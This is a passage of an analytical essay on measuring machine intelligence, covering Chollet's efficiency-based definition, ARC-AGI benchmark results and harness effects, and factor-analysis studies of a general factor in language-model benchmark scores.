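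The size of a solution is the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose this is 1,000 bits. If someone with access to the system before it has practised would need only 800 more bits to write the solution, P is 0.2. If someone with the simplest program for the practice situations would need 500 more bits, GD is 0.5.

The formula includes GD because the simplest rule that fits the practice examples often fails on new ones. In Chollet's example, a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails if the next number is −0.1 and the right label is "true". A program that stores the numbers and copies the label of the nearest one gets this right, because it kept more information than the practice examples required.

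Experience includes only information that the system hasn't yet absorbed. Chollet compares a fast learner that gets all it needs from the first ten steps of practice with a slow learner that needs a hundred. If both go through all hundred steps, the last 90 add to the slow learner's experience but not to the fast learner's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both learners reach a skill of 0.9, ω is 1, and each step that counts adds 0.03 to E. A third system reaches the same skill with very little practice because its programmers built in most of the solution.

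| System | P | E | GD | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

All three would score the same on a test of skill. The slow learner needed ten times as much experience as the fast one and scores about a sixth as high. The pre-programmed system practised least but scores lowest, because its built-in knowledge lowers its score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering GD.

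As with Legg and Hutter's formula, no one can calculate these scores for a real system. Chollet offers his formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the only valid definition of intelligence.

### Why the definition still needs a scope

The formula averages over only the tasks in a chosen "scope", weighted by ω, which Chollet says is subjective. It averages learning efficiency instead of performance, but the evaluator still has to choose and weight the tasks, as with Q.

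An unusual choice of tasks could make people look unintelligent. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb mountains but would be helpless on Venus. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds and argues that, for now, researchers can sensibly test intelligence only on the tasks that matter to people.

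Generality is therefore part of the definition. A system that could master any board game after one match, but could learn nothing else, would score high only if the scope consisted mostly of board games. The definition measures breadth by the tasks a system can learn rather than the tasks it can already do. By this standard, a four-year-old might score higher than a person with a PhD, because the score gives no credit for what the adult has already learned.

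### Grid puzzles

Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 along with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new starting grid and must draw the result. In one puzzle, the test-taker completes a symmetrical pattern, and in another, extends a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The original rules allowed three tries, and the score is the share of puzzles solved.

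The design follows the formula about as closely as a practical test can. Three examples give the test-taker very little experience of each rule. To keep priors equal, the puzzles rely only on what some developmental psychologists think people are born knowing about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Developers aren't supposed to know the rules of the evaluation puzzles in advance, so that they can't solve the puzzles themselves and build the answers into their systems.

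But the share of puzzles solved doesn't measure P, E or GD. A high score shows efficient learning only if these precautions worked. In 2019 Chollet listed several weaknesses in the test, including that he hadn't measured how much generalisation the puzzles require or shown that the score predicts anything else. He also warned that overlap between puzzles might allow unintelligent shortcuts.

Scores rose slowly and then very fast. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, about the same as the best models now.

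ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that were harder for AI. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle to check that people could solve it, and the final set included only puzzles that at least two of them solved. A puzzle could therefore qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%.

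ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, also holds a yearly competition for open-source programs. Each program has a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results released on 4 December. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold ARC Prize had set for that prize in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

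### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games that come with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted moves. The player has to find out by experiment which shapes matter, what the moves do and how to win.

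The score compares the number of actions a system takes to finish each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that finishes in 40 loses some credit. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

A typical person wouldn't score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Presumably testers failed to finish some levels and used too many actions on others.

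Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition. The player learns something about the game from each action, so the number of actions is a rough stand-in for E. In 2019 Chollet suggested a similar test, in which the test-taker could keep asking for new examples and the score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

The action count still leaves out both P and thinking. A model can produce pages of reasoning before it acts, while a person may just press a few keys to see what happens. Chollet's formula also excludes thinking time, so the comparison is fair by his definition, but it doesn't show that the model learned the game in less time or at a lower cost.

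ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the newer model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model select notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

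| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | None reported |

The December figures come from Faisal. ARC Prize doesn't publish any of the games scored in the table, so a model can't have memorised them.

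ARC Prize also measures efficiency by cost, and Astra did better on that measure too at a higher reasoning setting. With the standard harness, a full run at the medium setting scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions. Chollet's formula doesn't include money, though he mentions computing power and energy as other kinds of efficiency that someone could add. A system could use information efficiently while wasting a lot of electricity.

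### Does the score belong to the model?

The argument over the harness began in July. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on games that many people find easy, because the model had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's staff found in the records that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

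OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make models' weaknesses easier to see and to compare companies fairly. Both aims are sensible, but the harness handicaps some models more than others. Switching from the adapter to the standard harness lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by about 48. A person who lost their plans after every move would also play badly, and few people would judge that person's intelligence by the result.

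Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. This is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving reasoning, and it suggests that keeping a good record of the game may matter just as much.

However, the title of Constantin's article goes too far. Sol had much the same help in July and scored 38.3% on the public games, which seem to be easier than the hidden ones. Astra scored at least 98% on the hidden games at every setting from medium upwards. With memory intact, the newer model scored about 60 points higher than the older one, so the model matters at least as much as the harness. Constantin is right that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because both the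 model and the harness differ.

Zeng and colleagues got much better results from the older model with a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
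| Schema | 95.35% |

Schema's score is slightly inflated, because the team reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. But the same network scored anywhere from 13% to 95%, so the low score was poor evidence that it lacked the capacity to learn such games.

The high score is harder to interpret because Schema's designers also contributed to it. An adapter that preserves a model's reasoning adds no knowledge of the games, because everything it preserves came from the model or the game itself. But the advice to write the rules as a program and test them came from people who knew what kind of test the model would face, so it counts as part of P, Chollet's term for priors. Astra's 99.9% is therefore better evidence of Astra's own ability than Sol's 95.35% is of Sol's. That difference matters to a realist, who wants to know whether the capacity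 is in the model or in the harness.

### What training on similar puzzles buys

OpenAI trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles before the model's breakthrough in 2024. This was allowed, and the test puzzles were different. Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it can still learn from the public ones that the rules in these puzzles tend to involve symmetry, counting and bouncing lines. It then has part of the solution before it looks at the examples. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge (P) rises and generalisation difficulty (GD) falls, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

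Specialised training can raise the score. NVIDIA's team won the 2025 competition with a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically for the task. It beat far larger and more expensive models on ARC-AGI-2, but it would probably not beat them at drafting contracts or fixing software.

The company Poetiq faced a similar objection to its system, in which a language model writes and corrects a program for each puzzle. The Decoder reports that an observer pointed out that the solver was specific to ARC-AGI. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the wider system behind it is for general use. This resembles Chollet's distinction between a learner and its skill program. The reply is good only if the wider system, rather than Poetiq's engineers, specialised the solver.

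Small models trained only on grids have also solved some ARC puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that learned only from the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

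Vakde seems right to argue that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data, if we set aside language models and systems that practise on large numbers of artificial puzzles. These small networks may be the more impressive learners by Chollet's standard, even though the large models score much higher. The small networks also show that a system can solve a good share of the puzzles without any of the wider abilities people associate with intelligence.

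Counting all of a language model's training against it would be unfair. P includes only knowledge that helps with the task, so knowing the history of Mongolia doesn't raise P for a puzzle about symmetry. People also come to the test with decades of experience.

Chollet doesn't count strategies for learning among the priors a test should control for, because he considers them part of intelligence itself. If Astra learned from practice on thousands of games that the red object is usually an obstacle, it gained prior knowledge, but if it learned to try each control once, form a guess and test the guess, then in his view training made it more intelligent. The distinction matters for ARC-AGI-3, but he admits that it is partly subjective, and we can't tell from a score which kind of learning took place.

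Records of play are more informative. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game it noted the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and which control did what. The game was hidden, so the model could hardly have known these facts in advance and must have worked them out while playing. This is good evidence of fast learning within games of this type, whatever the model practised on beforehand.

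A different test is needed to show whether the ability extends to other types of task. Chollet proposed training a system on one game and then measuring how quickly it learns variants that its developers have never seen. In the closest example in OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But a sequel has a lot in common with the original, and one win doesn't show how much practice the model would need to become reliable. Developers could also measure the effect of practice directly by comparing copies of a model trained with and without similar puzzles.

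### Saturation and the moving standard

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees about the score but, as Constantin reports, doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its tests are meant to reveal the remaining gap between AI and humans. A perfect score on a few dozen games closes one known gap but doesn't show that there are no others.

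Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the model's rule-building is, and he expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) offers some support for this, reporting both the successor's perfect score and users' complaints about its failures. Such complaints are weak evidence, since people complain about every model, but a perfect score on these games doesn't guarantee reliability elsewhere.

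An old complaint is that critics move the standard whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each success by saying that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics had a point, since skill at chess isn't evidence of intelligence in a machine the way it is in a person. He added that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it tests the ability to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

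That reply works for chess but not for ARC, because Chollet designed ARC to be that kind of test. He predicted that a system with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human-like tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called the prediction highly speculative and said it might fail if the puzzles allowed shortcuts. Systems with such scores now exist, so researchers can test how well the scores predict learning on ordinary tasks.

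ARC Prize could treat its tests like the written part of a driving test, where failing shows that someone isn't ready to drive but passing doesn't show that they are. This position is consistent, but the harness results weaken it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ARC-AGI-3 in July largely because the software kept deleting its reasoning. That month, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores would matter little once models had better memory, which is roughly what happened two months later.

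The way ARC Prize chooses its tasks also affects what the scores mean. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so every new version starts with low scores, which are weak evidence of how capable the systems are. The time AI takes to solve each version is more informative. It took about five years for o3 to beat ARC-AGI-1, but just over five months for Astra to score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

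ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test for an "invention gap", using tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The move from puzzles to games was easy to defend against the complaint about moving standards, because Chollet had suggested an interactive test in 2019. Testing invention is a bigger departure, because Chollet defines intelligence as learning skills efficiently, and most people rarely invent anything. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks either, a low score won't show that AI learns less efficiently than they do. ARC Prize could answer much of the complaint by announcing, before any model takes the new test, what result would convince it that the gap had closed.

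## Looking for one general factor behind benchmark scores

Chollet judges a system's intelligence by how little practice it needs to learn a new task. Psychologists have mostly looked for intelligence in the pattern of people's scores across different tests. Researchers can look for the same pattern in language models because thousands of them have been tested on the same benchmarks. They nearly always find that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A single statistical variable accounts for much of the difference between models, but it is harder to say whether that variable is intelligence.

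### Spearman's inference

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on the rest. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains that this pattern, called the positive manifold, has been found repeatedly across different groups of people and sets of tests. According to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

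Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general ability, g, as well as on something peculiar to the test:

score on test j = λⱼ × g + eⱼ

Here λⱼ is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on g, and eⱼ covers everything else that affects the score, including luck. If the scores and g are in standard units and the e terms are uncorrelated with g and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

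Researchers can't observe g directly, but they can estimate each test's loading on it from the correlations between tests. In this example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, which is the square of the first test's loading. Three tests will usually fit some set of loadings, so testing for a single factor requires a fourth. If the fourth test correlates at 0.54 with the first, a single factor predicts correlations of 0.48 with the second and 0.42 with the third, and any other result counts against it.

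Factor analysis fits this equation to real scores, with one factor or several. Principal component analysis is a simpler method that looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component captures a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, the first principal component accounts for 68% of the variance in scores. The general factor would account for only 60% in a factor analysis, which separates out the variation specific to each test. Kearns points out that principal component analysis mixes quirks, such as the wording of a benchmark's instructions, with the supposed capabilities.

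Percentages from the two methods therefore aren't quite comparable. A first component's share of the variance also doesn't start from zero, since it is 20% with five completely unrelated tests and 50% with two.

### Thomson's reply

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a positive manifold can arise without any general ability, because different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose people have 100 small abilities, all independent of one another. Each of five tests draws on a random 60 of them, and a person's score on a test is the sum of its 60.

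Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, since 60% of the 60 in one test will also be in the other. Their correlation is therefore about 36/60, or 0.6, and the first component explains about 68% of the variance. A researcher who saw only the scores would find a general factor stronger than the usual one in people, even though by construction there is no general capacity. The component roughly measures a person's total across the 100 abilities.

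The size of the factor depends on how much the tests overlap. If each test drew on only 20 of the 100 abilities, the correlations would be about 0.2 and the first component would explain 36% of the variance.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Thomson's theory accepts a limited form of psychometric g but denies psychological g. Dhar and colleagues made much the same argument when they said that overlapping demands could explain why scores rise together.

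Thomson's explanation gets less natural as the correlations get stronger. Krakauer reports that, for language models, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance on five tests. That requires correlations of about 0.875 between the tests, so each test would have to draw on 87 or 88 of the 100 abilities. A realist could fairly reply that 100 abilities that nearly always work together are parts of one capacity.

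### The factor in language models

Researchers looking for a general factor in language models treat each model as a person taking tests and each benchmark as a test. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they concluded that the models did not have a single underlying capability. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

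With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly. One common index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The three factors were also correlated, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could partly explain all three.

Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger group of models, those on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The four-way division didn't fit the data. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac's final version had a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

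They call the result "artificial general ability" because they hesitate to call it intelligence. The models may be showing achievement, meaning expertise acquired from training data, rather than an ability to solve new problems. The statistics can't distinguish between the two, because scores will also rise and fall together if some models have learned more than others.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor behind 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. It explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on it was above 0.76.

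In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found a similar factor in tests of creativity. They gave 83 models 67 sets of tasks in six areas, including humour, storytelling and scientific ideas, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance. That factor's correlation was only 0.55 with a reasoning test and 0.62 with a knowledge test. So different families of tests can have different dominant factors.

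The studies' findings are more similar than their headlines make them seem. The formula above uses the average correlation to give a minimum for the first component's share, so we can roughly compare most of the studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | at least 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | at least 75% |
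| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | at least 66% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 areas | about 0.78 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.88 | 90% |

The study that found three factors would also have found a large first component. Researchers who extract one factor and those who extract three are partly describing the same pattern at different levels of detail.

### Did the factor fall?

Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed along with the way developers build models. The main result, the 90%, comes from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

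Some of that is because later models are better at almost everything. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, so steady progress can't be the whole explanation.

Krakauer also divided 22 models into periods and analysed four of the benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

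| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped following the same recipe of training ever larger networks on more data. In the last period, models that reason at length before answering supposedly added a second dimension that separates deep search from broad recall.

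The 64% is almost worthless as evidence of this because it rests on four models. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that the second dimension can't be confirmed with so few models, and the standard check, which compares the results with those from shuffled data, can't be run on this group.

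The evidence for the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is also weak. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about zero to 0.96. Krakauer reports a statistically significant change in early 2024, but concedes that the test cannot easily distinguish a change in structure from a trend over time.

Even if the fall is real, it may not mean that models have specialised. Spearman noticed that correlations between tests were weaker in an abler group of people than in a less able one, 0.47 against 0.78. Hernández-Orallo describes one explanation, from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, that the abler groups varied less. When people differ less in general ability, more of the variation in their scores comes from whatever is specific to each test.

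This effect is large enough to account for Krakauer's numbers. Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.9 because of a general factor, so the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. If a later group of models has half the spread in general ability and everything else stays the same, including how strongly the factor affects each benchmark, the correlations fall to about 0.69 and the first component's share falls to 77%.

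Easy tests can also make the correlations between scores weaker in an abler group. When researchers gave the abler group harder problems in a 1995 experiment that Hernández-Orallo cites, its correlations were no longer weaker. GSM8K contains school mathematics, so recent models have little room to differ on it. Hernández-Orallo also looked for weaker correlations among the better programs in a 2015 video-game competition and in a simulated world, but found them in neither.

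Krakauer's counts of benchmarks are inconsistent too. In one place, Krakauer counts 28 pairs among six benchmarks, but that is the number for eight, and six have 15. In another, the count for the five-benchmark set is 15 pairs instead of 10. This matters because the sets give different results. The weakest correlation among the eight benchmarks is 0.42, while among the six, HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU correlate at only 0.04. For the nine models with scores on all six, the first component explains 62% of the variance, so changing the models and benchmarks slightly has as large an effect as the supposed change between generations.

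Krakauer also finds that removing the first component turns seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the effect is a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

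### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Release date can produce a strong correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose models' scores in translation and chess both rise by 10 points a year for six years, for unrelated reasons, and each model also differs from the trend in each skill by about 6 points at random. The two scores will correlate at about 0.89 across all the models, but at zero among models released on the same day.

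Model size has a similar effect, because larger networks tend to do better on most benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's size correlated at 0.70 with their comprehension factor and at about 0.5 with the other two. Companies release small and large models in the same month, so removing Krakauer's time trend doesn't remove the effect of size.

Most developers also train on much the same text from the internet. If one model's training data includes more textbooks than another's, it may do better at history, chemistry and law together, without being any better at using what it has learned. Developers also know which benchmarks get attention, and a company that prepares its model for one famous benchmark probably prepares it for the others. In that case, the general factor partly measures how much effort companies put into preparing for benchmarks.

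Many models are also slight variants of one another. Anyone can take an openly available model, train it a little further and upload it under a new name. Suppose a leaderboard has 200 versions of a strong model and 200 of a weak one. Any two benchmarks on which the strong model leads will correlate almost perfectly across the 400 entries, but we have learned only that one model is better than the other.

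Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used a clustering program to discard near copies, which left 2,680. After dropping 264 that had disappeared from the site and one duplicate, they removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Their results were much the same with 591, 1,599 or 2,415 models, so near copies don't seem to explain them. But models with quite different names can have the same ancestor.

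*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* deals with ancestry more directly. It analyzes more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and controls for the shared influence of the base models from which developers made the others. After this adjustment, it finds three linked capabilities, running from general problem solving through following instructions to mathematical reasoning. The links are inferred from scores, so their direction depends on the method's assumptions.

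### Is the factor just size?

Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between the 19 groups of questions, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict. By the formula, the first component's minimum share falls from about 66% to about 51%. Size clearly matters, but the general factor that remains is at least as strong as the one in people.

Kearns's case for calling the general factor a stand-in for model size rests largely on comparing two analyses. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together. Kearns then let size influence the capabilities and used an S-shaped curve to relate capabilities to scores, because scores flatten out near chance and near 100%. With these changes, no single factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

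But Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without size, and the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve alone divided the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference to the shares. This doesn't support the conclusion that accounting for size shows the general factor to be illusory. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in that factor.

The factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. People with more muscle can lift, throw and push more, but we still treat strength as a real ability rather than just a stand-in for muscle. If larger networks have more of some general capacity, subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Kearns's model seems to allow for this, since in it size affects scores through the capabilities.

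Kearns's method deals less fully with the other problems. It allows for errors specific to each group of questions, but it doesn't include models' release dates or ancestry, and all 19 groups come from one collection of multiple-choice questions. A model that is good at multiple choice will do better on all of them, whatever the subject. Kearns mentions two limitations: the format and the possibility that companies release only the models that did well in their own tests.

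### What a benchmark measures

A high score on a mathematics benchmark is evidence of mathematical ability only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its makers say it measures. Kearns describes two classic checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

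Benchmarks easily pass the first check but often do poorly on the second. If mathematics scores predict geography scores as well as they predict other mathematics scores, they give no evidence that mathematical ability is separate from other abilities in language models. In Kearns's data, however, two groups of questions that both involve remembering details from a list correlate at 0.93, while questions about sports and puzzles about liars correlate at only 0.11.

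Benchmark labels are less reliable than they look. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog. Ilić and Gignac count it as a test of reasoning. Burnell, Hao and colleagues labelled it a test of knowledge, but in their analysis it grouped with the comprehension tasks. They also found that a benchmark for social bias and one for common falsehoods loaded almost entirely on the reasoning factor. If a developer reports progress against bias on such a test, the improvement may mostly reflect better reasoning.

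There is also some evidence that tests validated in people measure something else in a machine. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three human psychological tests for language models: Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern; a search for hidden tokens that tests working memory; and a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. In the token search, people struggle mainly to remember where they have already looked. The models had a full record of their moves but still made mistakes because they failed to use it. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty in roughly the same conditions as people.

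### A strong factor among narrow models

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, not how general any of them is. In this invented example, two groups of three models take the same three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| A2 | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| A3 | 90 | 60 | 3 |
| B1 | 91 | 90 | 89 |
| B2 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
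| B3 | 90 | 89 | 91 |

Someone who wants a general assistant should choose from group B, where each model scores about 90 on everything, rather than from group A, where no model can do much with images. Yet a single factor explains all of the variance in group A, where every correlation is 1, and there is no general factor in group B, where every correlation is −0.5.

The same thing can happen with real test-takers. In the maze experiment, some people scored as very general although the group had no dominant factor. Hernández-Orallo adds that the positive manifold depends on both the particular set of tests and the particular population taking them, and either can change. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that factor-analysis results are valid only for the population of models tested.

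Factor analysis can also miss a weakness that every model shares. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-ability profile. If every model in a study scored zero on that test, its scores could not correlate with anything, and the researchers would have to leave it out. The remaining tests could still produce an equally strong factor.

If one factor explains 75% of the variance in benchmark scores, we can use how a model compares with the others overall to make a good guess at how it compares on a particular benchmark. This is useful for ranking models and saves money on testing. It doesn't mean that models are 75% general, or that three quarters of a model's ability is intelligence, and the result is compatible with both Spearman's explanation and Thomson's.

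### Evidence for a cause

If the general factor is real, it should predict scores on new tests, but Thomson's explanation allows for that too. In the example with 100 small abilities, the average of the five test scores would correlate at about 0.73 with scores on a sixth test of the same kind, because the sixth test would draw on many of the same abilities.

Predictions about very different tests are more informative, because overlap between the tests is less likely to explain a success. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their ten models' overall scores on the three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. That is impressive, though in people the general factors from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, according to research that Krakauer cites. The picture version of Raven's matrices, however, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark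 average. Ten models are too few to conclude much from one low correlation, but it counts against the view that standard benchmarks measure general intelligence, because the matrices are a classic psychological test of reasoning.

Interfering with the network itself would be an even better test. If one capacity drives all the scores, disabling the part of the network responsible for it should lower every score, with larger drops on the tests that load more heavily on the general factor.

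The number of benchmarks matters. With Thomson's numbers, each of the 100 small abilities has a 60% chance of being used in any given test, so about eight will be used in all five tests by chance. A researcher who disabled one of those eight would see every score fall and might mistake that ability for general intelligence. With 20 tests, the chance that any ability is used in all of them is less than one in 250.

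The researcher would also have to rule out trivial explanations. Blindfolding a person lowers their score on every written test without making them less intelligent. Damage that stops a model from reading the question or writing a clear answer will likewise lower all its scores.

Beaty and colleagues asked 18 models to be "creative" instead of "effective", and their creativity scores rose by about 1.4 standard deviations. Turning on extended reasoning in ten other models raised scores by only about a quarter as much, which suggests that the creativity tests measure more than reasoning. But the instruction probably changed the models' goal rather than their ability.

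Other changes move scores in different directions. Haznitrama and colleagues tested four models on Raven's matrices and found that turning off extended reasoning improved their scores on multiple-choice questions in text form. The results were mixed when the models had to write their own answers or look at pictures. In the data of Burnell, Hao and colleagues, models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). These correlations come from comparing models, not from an experiment, but they are hard to reconcile with a single capacity behind all the tasks.

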